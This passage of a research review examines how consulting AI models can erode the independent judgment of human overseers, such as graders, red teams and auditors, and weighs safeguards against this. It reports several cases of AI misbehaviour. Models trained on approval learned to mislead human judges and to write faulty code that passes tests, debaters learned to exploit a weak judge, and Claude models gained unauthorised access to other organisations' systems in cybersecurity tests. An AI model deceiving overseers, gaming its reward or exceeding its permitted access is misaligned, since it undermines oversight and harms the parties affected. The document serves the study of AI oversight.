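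*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Participants answered before and after seeing arguments, as in a judge-advisor experiment. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Among those with a single adviser, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which was not a significant difference. Some of the gain from debate may be an artefact, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing on these two-choice questions, so even random second guesses would have raised its accuracy.

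Debate has limits that matter for oversight. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater on the wrong side could invent a rival version of the story. Carro and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that debate does not consistently beat direct answering when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. Using a weaker AI as the judge is not a safe substitute either. In one of Carro and colleagues' comparisons, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

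### When the adviser is usually right

Using an adviser who is wrong half the time makes an experiment efficient, but it makes deference look worse than it usually is. Always following that adviser would give 50% accuracy, while always following a model that is right 75% of the time would give 75%. A useful oversight method has to be more accurate than always following the model.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this more realistic case by telling participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. In the first study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but it did when the model was wrong, which is when an overseer's judgment matters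 most.

In the second study, people checked the model's long answers by searching online, and some also received the model's guidance on how to check them. The guidance did not help overall. In both groups, searching made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. An overseer who checks an answer may therefore become more confident in a view that came from the model.

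Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people talking with a model answered hard questions better than either could alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the original success may have come from participants answering from memory when they could and otherwise deferring to the model. If so, people mainly contributed knowledge the model lacked, and they will have less of it to contribute as models improve.

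Debate may limit deference even when models choose which answer to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested this with AI judges, which followed a debater's chosen answer less often than a single adviser's. This made the judges slightly less accurate when the model had chosen correctly, but their verdicts were also less likely to reinforce wrong answers in training.

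### From labels to the next model

A wrong verdict affects more than one answer if developers use it to train a model. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and an adviser's influence can pass through it in a loop:

1. A model advises graders, whose scores move toward its view.
2. The developer trains a reward model to predict the graders' scores.
3. The developer trains a new model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.
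4. The new model, or a critic built from it, advises the next graders.

A simple calculation shows how this could make an error last. Suppose a model scores a certain kind of answer 10 points too high, while graders' own scores are correct on average. Graders give the model's score a weight of w, and the next model learns to reproduce their final scores exactly. Then:

next model's error = (1 − w) × graders' own error + w × current model's error

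If the graders' unaided judgment stays sound, each round of training removes part of the error. But suppose their own scores also move toward the model's by a tenth of the gap in each generation, as people's first answers did much faster in the experiment with faces:

| Graders' behaviour | Model's error at first | After one generation | After five | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the model | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
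| Weight of 0.5, no drift | 10 | 5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Weight of 0.8, no drift | 10 | 8 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Weight of 0.8, with drift | 10 | 8 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Heavy reliance by itself only delays the correction. If the graders' own judgment also drifts, a third of the original error becomes permanent. Their scores eventually become 3.3 points too high, like the model's, so there is no disagreement to reveal the error. The calculation leaves out things that could help, such as fresh graders or outside feedback. It also assumes that training copies the labels faithfully, although Glickman and Sharot's network exaggerated the bias in its human labels.

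Training can amplify a bias as well as copy it. A new model earns reward for whatever graders approve, so the flaws they miss can survive or spread even as the ones they catch become rarer. If graders and their critic overlook the same flaws, training does not discourage the model from producing them.

### Evidence about the loop

McAleese and colleagues recognised that critics could introduce consistent new biases into labels and so degrade training. They explain that the ideal test would be to train one model on labels from assisted contractors and another on labels from unassisted ones, then compare the code the two models write. That was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

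Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a later part of the loop. They trained models to earn approval, then asked people to judge the models' answers within a few minutes. One of their reward models came close to the loop described above, because it learned from verdicts that Khan and colleagues' judges had given on arguments, some of them written by GPT-4. Another learned from the preferences of chatbot users. For programming, the reward depended on two simple tests. The table shows how often people approved answers that were wrong:

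| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Earlier judges' verdicts | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, people's accuracy when the model argued for a wrong answer fell from 59% to about 35%, which is worse than guessing between the two options. The trained models hardly became more accurate. On the reading questions, they learned to invent more convincing evidence and argue more consistently. On the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and still passed the evaluators' tests.

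Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the set-up probably inflated these results. The reward models for the reading task never saw the stories, so they had little basis for rewarding an argument for being true rather than for sounding good. The model being trained saw stories cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When the critics fixed these problems and used a newer model, training with the reward based on users' preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

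The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators, test a corrected version of the reward that was based on earlier judges' verdicts, or retrain the programming model. They also accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead people. But their results are good reason to doubt that ordinary training would have effects as large as those in the table.

The dispute also suggests that training favours true answers when the reward contains enough information about what is true. Wen and colleagues similarly found that models they trained directly on correctness misled people far less often. Labels from overseers who mostly repeat a model's view contain less independent information about the truth, so eroded judgment could make training more likely to reward persuasion.

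Some newer research uses debate to train models. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. In one, by Kenton and colleagues, debate training reduced reward hacking (exploiting weaknesses in the reward) compared with standard training on AI feedback. In the other, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries of judges with different weaknesses might help.

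Debate may not keep pace with stronger models either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an analysis of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but every method did worse as the gap between the overseer and the system grew.

### What human judgment still adds

Losing independent human judgment would reduce accuracy mainly on tasks that people still judge better than models do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one task on which people still seem to have an advantage, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The correct choice was the one that an experienced researcher had strongly preferred. The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose correctly on 60% of the 92 pairs, while the estimate for human researchers was 77%.

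Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and most models were statistically indistinguishable from chance. The gap between people and models comes from a selected set of cases. Ten researchers scored proposals alone, then discussed them with a partner and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals for which a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The benchmark also uses human preferences as the correct answers, so a mistake that researchers share counts as correct.

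Across all judgments, researchers' preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after. Researchers were always compared with those who had taken part in a different discussion, so partners could not raise the figure just by persuading each other.

This makes confidence transfer a particular concern. The filter worked because strong confidence helped identify judgments that other experts shared. If researchers had picked up their confidence from a model, their "strong" confidence might have reflected how sure the model sounded.

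Even a weak adviser could lower a researcher's accuracy on this task. If the researcher chooses correctly 77% of the time and the model 60% of the time, with independent errors, they disagree on about 45% of pairs, and the researcher is right in more than two thirds of those disagreements. If the researcher switches to the model's choice in 40% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, the researcher's accuracy falls from 77% to about 70%. That switching rate is within the range that Tsuchiya and Baba found for people with a single AI adviser.

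## Does consulting models narrow what red teams and outside auditors look for?

Unlike a grader, who is given an answer to score, a red team has to think of failures nobody has listed, find out whether the system produces them, and judge how serious they are. Outside auditors face much the same task when they have no agreed list of tests. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they have no such list for the most worrying risks. According to Cotra, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders could cleanly check.

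Red teams and auditors who consult a model could all get the same ideas and leave a whole class of failures untested. They could also adopt the model's view of which failures matter. This narrowing is especially hard to notice afterwards because a test that nobody thought of leaves nothing to recheck, unlike an answer that a grader scored wrongly by copying a model.

### Where models enter the work

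A red-teamer can ask a model to propose tests, run them, grade the transcripts (the records of what the tested system did) or draft the findings. A model has limited influence on what the team looks for when it runs a test the team designed, but it can set the limits of the whole search when it proposes the tests. A model that drafts the findings also suggests how serious they are.

Red teams and auditors find it hardest to avoid using models when grading transcripts, because there are so many to read. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, which relied on AI agents, covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. But it missed a set of transcripts in which the models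 also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and found a fourth incident in it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. The company found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 77 working years to read all 9.2 million, so the realistic alternative to using a model was a much smaller search. But a Claude model was judging the conduct of Claude models. If it underrated some kind of misconduct, it could have done so across every transcript, and people who checked only the cases it escalated would not have found out. The gap in the first search was found because staff were using the same material for a different job.

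### How ideas can improve while the pool shrinks

In the best-known experiment on AI and the variety of ideas, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write short stories and let some of them get ideas from a language model (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*). The 600 raters thought the AI-assisted stories were better, and less creative writers gained the most, but the assisted stories were also more alike. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) reported a similar loss of variety in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*.

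These two effects are compatible because each writer sees only their own story. A writer who replaces a weak idea with the model's stronger one improves the story but cannot tell that other writers received nearly the same suggestion.

A red team should care more about the pool, since it needs only one member to think of the right test. Take a team whose members each have a 20% chance, independently, of thinking of the test that would expose a particular flaw. They start using a model that suggests the right test for 20% of flaws, and everyone runs whatever it suggests. Going through the suggestions takes time, so each member's own chance of finding any of the other flaws falls to 10%. For a team of n people, the chance of finding a flaw is then:

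0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

| Team size | Chance of finding a flaw without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 36% | 35% |
| 5 | 67% | 53% |
| 10 | 89% | 72% |

With the model, each red-teamer becomes more productive, but any team of two or more finds fewer flaws. A manager who evaluated them individually would conclude that the model was helping.

The team finds fewer flaws with the model because its members search less well on their own. If the five members used the model's suggestions and still searched as well as before, they would find 74% of flaws, more than they found without it. They would still find more with the model as long as each member's own chance of finding a given flaw stayed above about 16%. The drop to 10% is an assumption, but not a far-fetched one, since the labelers whom Saunders and colleagues studied contributed roughly half as many critiques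 of their own when they had the model's.

The calculation also assumes that the model gives everyone the same suggestions. Two studies described in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) make this plausible. Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that on creative tasks, different models' responses resembled one another much more than different people's did. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that model-written code varied less than the code in the model's training data, and that changing the prompt or the randomness setting did not solve the problem.

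Asking models for more original ideas may not prevent this narrowing either. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested ways of prompting models to be more creative. Some methods made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different companies' models remained alike and focused heavily on digital technology. A red team that asked several such models how a system might cause harm could get a long list of software attacks but little about, say, a tired employee who approves whatever the system requests.

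Some evidence suggests that consulting models need not narrow a search. In the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code's methods varied more than the human teams' methods, so a model can widen a search when someone runs it many times. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) suggests that people's ideas become less alike if the model takes on several different characters. Researchers also still disagree about how similar models' open-ended answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made a prominent case that they are very similar, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-evaluates that case.

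This evidence comes from writers, analysts and models working alone, so applying it to red teams is an inference. Unlike the writers, red-teamers can see whether an attack works, so they may drop the model's suggestions after a few failures and go back to their own ideas. But a suggestion that works could narrow their search, because it gives them a real finding to report and a reason to keep looking in the same place.

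### Does another company's model restore independence?

A team worried about relying on one model could ask another company's model for a second opinion. This helps less if the two models make the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

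Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. The researchers estimated that in the first dataset, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they came from different companies and 62% if they came from the same one. In the larger dataset, sharing a company raised that rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an underlying architecture raised it by about 8 more.

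Accuracy mattered more. The estimates for the first dataset imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. An auditor who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore end up with a pair that is especially likely to share mistakes.

A second model can still help an auditor catch the first model's errors. Suppose the first model is wrong on 100 cases, the second is also wrong on 50 of them, and the two give the same wrong answer in 60% of those 50. The auditor then sees agreement on 30 errors and disagreement on the other 70, which is a reason to check those 70 more closely. This works only when both models answer the same question. If neither model mentions a certain kind of failure, the auditor sees no disagreement about it.

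Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at whether the problem gets worse as models improve. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers needed a measure that removes this. They built on an older one:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement is how often this would happen if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, and the second model is wrong on 55% of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and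 accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

The researchers applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

Similarity also affected how models graded one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, but the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

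If the same thing happens with conduct, a model grading transcripts might fail to flag behaviour that it would have produced itself. A red team that based its own severity judgments on that model's would be too lenient in the same way. Neither study tested this, since both dealt with right and wrong answers. The models they studied also date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are a poor guide to how alike today's best models are, though the trend gives little reason to think they have become less alike.

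### Independence from the company and from its model

People usually call an audit independent when the auditor has no stake in the result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Illinois set similar conditions in SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. From 2028, each developer must hire an outside auditor every year, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, which cannot depend on the audit's results.

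An auditor could meet all these financial conditions and still ask the developer's own model what to test and how serious the results are. Relying on the model matters more when an auditor has to notice what a company's risk assessment left out than in the parts of an Illinois audit that can follow a list, such as checking whether a developer has met the law's requirements.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. The reviewers noticed that the company had counted a missing survey response as a "no". They also noticed that the argument left out the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate it. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. A reviewer who had asked a model only whether the conclusion was correct might have got the right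 answer and missed both problems.

Another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had limited organisational independence. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, and the company could redact the review or veto its publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their judgment was still clearly their own. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

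Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the document under review, has a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Anyone who reads that section before forming their own view has in effect consulted one of the company's models about the risk its models pose.

Outside evaluators also use AI in their own work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments but uses model access and tokens (units of model use) from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for evaluations, research and engineering. In autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

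METR had other sources, including about fifteen interviews with staff, and there is no sign that a model swayed its conclusions. But the analysts in Anthropic's trial were also using an agent for data analysis when it led them toward its preferred methods. Outsiders would struggle to detect such an influence on METR because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

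Hiring more evaluators may not solve the problem. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Three organisations with no ties to one another could still overlook the same failure if each asked Claude where to look.

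## Which safeguards keep overseers' judgment independent?

An organisation can decide when its overseers see a model's view, in what form, and whether some never see it. These choices protect different kinds of independence. Some guarantee only that an overseer reached a verdict before seeing the model's, while others may preserve overseers' skill or stop them from making the same errors as the model.

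### Recording a verdict before seeing advice

The simplest safeguard is software that hides the model's verdict until the overseer has entered their own. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this order in two simulations of court decisions. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw a rating, supposedly from an AI, that fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's rating and decided whether to confirm or change it. The others did these steps in the reverse order.

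On the case the AI got wrong, 66.2% of people who had not yet seen its rating judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. But after the first group saw the rating, only 43.2% of them gave the right final answer, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who saw the rating at the start. Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first adopted the AI's wrong rating, while 32 chose "medium". Seeing the rating seems to have made people doubt a correct answer more often than it convinced them of a wrong one.

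A second experiment with 260 people, nine cases and clearer evidence gave similar results. When the AI wrongly suggested guilt, people who had not seen its rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had seen it. Once everyone had seen the AI's ratings, about 30% of each group were right on all three cases that the AI got wrong.

So a lab gains little from making graders commit to a score if it uses only their final scores. It should keep the first scores and compare them with the model's, as in the method that collects separate judgments and breaks ties with a second person. Agudo and colleagues similarly suggest that a person should decide, an AI should offer a second opinion, and another person or a committee should examine any disagreement. Answering first did help in an experiment they cite by Green and Chen (2019), where people who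 gave a judgment both before and after seeing an algorithm's were the most accurate.

Some real systems show their advice before the official has made a judgment. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on one of these, RisCanvi, which rates how likely Catalan prisoners are to reoffend and asks officials to confirm or change the rating. Officials disagreed with it 3.2% of the time, even though only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high risk went on to reoffend.

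Answering before seeing the AI's advice takes some time, and it protects a verdict only from the advice on that case. It does not prevent the drift in first answers that Glickman and Sharot found.

### Warning people about errors

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning stops people from learning an AI's bias. They gave 616 new participants the tissue-sample task from their earlier experiments, with an AI that again got one kind of sample wrong. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

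In the first experiment, some people read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment | Group | With the AI on | After it was switched off |
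|---|---|---|---|
| First | Read "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | Read "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | No information | 29% | 19% |
| Second | Warned | 17% | 14% |
| Second | Not warned | 30% | 28% |
| Third | Warned | 32% | 15% |
| Third | Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Third | Warned, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning helped most in the second experiment, where it roughly halved errors overall. Even there, it accounted for only about 4% of the variation in error rates that other factors left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.039). In the first experiment, the groups differed significantly only in the second half of the assisted samples, where people who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people with no information.

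In the third experiment, which repeated the second, the warning had almost no benefit while the AI was on. After the AI was switched off, warned people made fewer errors than unwarned people, but that difference was not significant either. Vicente and Matute still infer some protection, because unwarned people did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, while warned people did not. This support is weak because the warned group's error rate was still more than twice that of people who had never had the AI, and the experiment may have been too small to confirm that difference.

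The warnings also did not detectably change how people classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they apparently did not remove any false rule people had learned from the AI.

These effects were probably modest because people who know how often an AI is wrong still don't know which recommendations to reject. In the first experiment, people with no information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but made the most errors. A lab that knows a model's blind spots could describe them to its graders, which would be more specific than any warning tested here but less specific than feedback on individual cases.

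Warnings take almost no effort to add, and in the first experiment they did not lead people to reject the AI's correct recommendations. But Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues (2024) in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### Making people think before they accept

Answering first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance of advice. Others include checklists, enforced pauses, and having to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered before seeing its suggestion did better than people who saw it first, although the suggestion influenced both groups.

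Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that in some studies such interventions made people more inclined to follow an AI.

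The designs that reduced overreliance most were also often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A grader who must give written reasons for hundreds of scores could soon start typing anything into the box. Paying for accuracy might help, but in the film-question experiments it only modestly reduced the harm from bad advice. A lab could instead require written reasoning on a random tenth of cases and check that sample carefully. This would give overseers regular practice without slowing all of their work.

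### Asking for evidence or for both sides

A model can help without recommending a decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the biased advice only flagged something about the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

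This fits the result from Google DeepMind's raters, who relied on the AI fact-checker more appropriately when they saw its evidence but not its conclusion. An overseer could likewise ask a model to find the relevant passages in a transcript but not to say whether they amount to misconduct. The overseer would still make that judgment, which should help preserve skill. But the model would still choose the passages, so it could hide a failure by leaving it out.

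An overseer can also ask for the best case on each side. The evidence for this is mixed. Debate helped people more than a single adviser did, but in the study by Recchia and colleagues, arguments for both answers improved accuracy only when the model was wrong. Hearing both sides might also have weakened the coding agent's influence on the analysts in Anthropic's trial. The main drawbacks are the reading time and the risk that a weak case seems as credible as a strong one. If the same model writes both cases, both will leave out whatever the model tends to miss.

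### An AI that sometimes withholds advice

Developers increasingly design AI systems to withhold advice in some cases, for example when a model is uncertain. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found that whether people rely less on an AI that sometimes withholds advice depends on how expert they think they are.

In their experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. They chose from four or five options, two of which were good, then saw the AI's response and could change their answer. For about half of the participants, the AI withheld advice on two of the first six decisions, chosen at random. The rest received advice every time. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not picked, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it:

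| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as expert (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-rated experts were more likely to accept the AI's advice later if it had sometimes abstained from giving any. The small fall in acceptance among everyone else was not significant, although the two groups did respond differently. Experts who received constant advice seem to have tired of it. When their first answer was poor, they accepted the AI's advice 57% of the time early on and 41% later, whereas acceptance did not fall among experts whose AI sometimes abstained. The researchers attribute the effect of abstention to reduced mental effort, but they estimate that this explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

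Professional overseers probably resemble the self-rated experts, so abstention could make them more receptive to a model's advice. That would be harmful if they also accepted more bad advice, but all the advice in this experiment was sound, so the results cannot show whether experts would do so.

Abstention may still protect overseers in other ways. Judging cases alone when the AI abstains gives them practice, and a model that abstained when it was likely to be wrong would mislead them less often. The experiment tested neither benefit, because the AI abstained at random. A lab worried about deliberate deception should not let the model choose when to abstain, because a model hiding its own misconduct could confidently reassure overseers about the cases where it misbehaved. Separate software could instead choose at random when the model abstains.

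### Consulting several AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba also compared panels of one, three and five AI advisers. Final answers were more accurate with three advisers than with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (medians of 68% and 64%), but not detectably so on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement within the panel had a strong effect. The table shows how often people with three advisers gave up their first answer when the majority contradicted it:

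| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed and were right | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| All three agreed and were wrong | 79% | 58% | 68% |
| One dissented and the majority was right | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| One dissented and the majority was wrong | 40% | 25% | 35% |

A single dissenter roughly halved the pressure to conform. But people were almost as likely to follow a wrong majority as a right one, with or without a dissenter. The dissenter therefore made them defer less without making them much better at recognising errors. An organisation that worries more about missed errors than false alarms might still want a dissenter. Some participants said they felt they had to go along with the majority, while others treated the votes as statistical evidence.

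When five advisers split three to two, people became less confident and advice did not improve their accuracy. This is a more sensible reaction than it looks, as a 2026 extension of Condorcet's jury theorem helps to explain. The original theorem, from 1785, concerns voters who each have the same better-than-even chance of being right and whose errors are independent. As their number grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right. Sasahara and colleagues point out that visible disagreement becomes almost certain too. If each of K advisers is right with probability p, and q = 1 − p, the chance that at least two advisers end up on each side is:

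1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p)

If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they split three to two on 44% of questions. Their majority is right 84% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time when the split is three to two, which is no better than a single adviser. With 20 such advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is nearly always right, but an overseer would still see at least two dissenters on about 61% of questions.

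As a panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become more likely, but at different speeds. If the advisers are at least 80% accurate, a correct majority is more likely than a split at any panel size. Below 80%, a split eventually becomes more likely, starting at 14 advisers when accuracy is 70% and at six when it is 60%. Disagreement therefore doesn't prove that a panel has failed. Sasahara and colleagues recommend that systems explain how much disagreement to expect and keep a minority's warning visible if it points to a serious risk.

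All of this assumes independent errors, which today's models do not have. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the second follows from the first. A standard formula converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, r, into the number of independent judges that k judges are worth:

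effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The nine models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best model was right 71.8% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may have been defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

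Tsuchiya and Baba used small statistical models as advisers, chosen for their varied predictions, and had GPT-4o write the explanations. An overseer who consults several leading language models would probably see less dissent and get less protection. Sasahara and colleagues suggest a check for shared errors, which are likely if a panel splits less often than the formula predicts, even after allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy. Consulting a panel also doesn't improve the overseer's own skill, since reading five opinions gives no more practice than reading one.

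### Keeping some cases and reviewers free of AI

An organisation could also have overseers judge some cases without a model, which would maintain their skill. It could keep some reviewers who never use a model for this work. This would do more to keep human errors independent of the model's, because these reviewers would not have absorbed its habits from earlier advice.

This is a proposal, but the third warning experiment gives some idea of its value. Warned participants misclassified 32% of the misleading samples while they had the AI. If two such people checked every sample, and their errors were otherwise unrelated, both would be wrong on about 10% of the misleading ones. People who had never had the AI misclassified only 4%, so replacing one of the two checkers with such a person would lower the figure to about 1%. The benefit would be smaller on harder material, where people working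 alone make many more mistakes.

Reviewers who work without AI help would be slower and would miss problems that a model could have pointed out, so they would make most sense where a single missed failure would do great harm. They would also be hard to isolate. They would have to avoid discussing cases with colleagues who had consulted the model, and reading the output of the system under review could still shift their judgment.

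### Measuring erosion

An organisation that uses any of these safeguards would still need to check whether they work. The proposed plan below combines methods from the experiments.

Overseers would judge a set of cases without help before they first use a model and every few months afterwards, and colleagues who work without a model would judge the same cases for comparison. The unaided phase in Vicente and Matute's experiments suggests including cases that the model gets right, cases that it gets wrong, and borderline cases with no right answer. If overseers made more errors only on the cases the model gets wrong, that would suggest they had absorbed its bias, while more errors on the cases it gets right as well would suggest they had lost skill. On borderline cases, a shift toward the model's usual verdict would show a change in judgment that accuracy scores cannot measure.

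Such tests would work better for teams than for individuals. Suppose the error rate on cases that the model gets wrong rises from 6% to 15%, the rates for the never-assisted and warned groups after the AI was switched off. A grader who judged ten such cases would make about 1.5 errors instead of 0.6, which could easily be chance. Twenty graders who each judged ten would together make about 30 errors instead of 12, a difference roughly three times its standard error if their errors are unrelated.

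The organisation could also plant errors in ordinary work, much as OpenAI's researchers inserted bugs to test CriticGPT. It would give overseers flawed answers with advice that sometimes mentions the flaw and sometimes approves the answer. A growing gap between the catch rates in the two cases would mean that overseers were searching less for themselves. Planted approvals could teach overseers a bad habit, so the organisation should reveal each one soon afterwards, which would also give them feedback. It would have to keep these cases out of training data.

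A third measure is how often overseers' first answers match the model's over several months. Raw agreement is misleading, because it rises when overseers simply become more accurate. The organisation therefore needs known answers for at least a sample of cases. Here is an invented example of a grader making yes-or-no decisions alongside a model that is right 88% of the time:

| | At the start | Six months later |
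|---|---|---|
| Grader's first answers that are right | 75% | 80% |
| Agreement with the model | 72% | 78% |
| Agreement expected if errors were independent | 69% | 73% |
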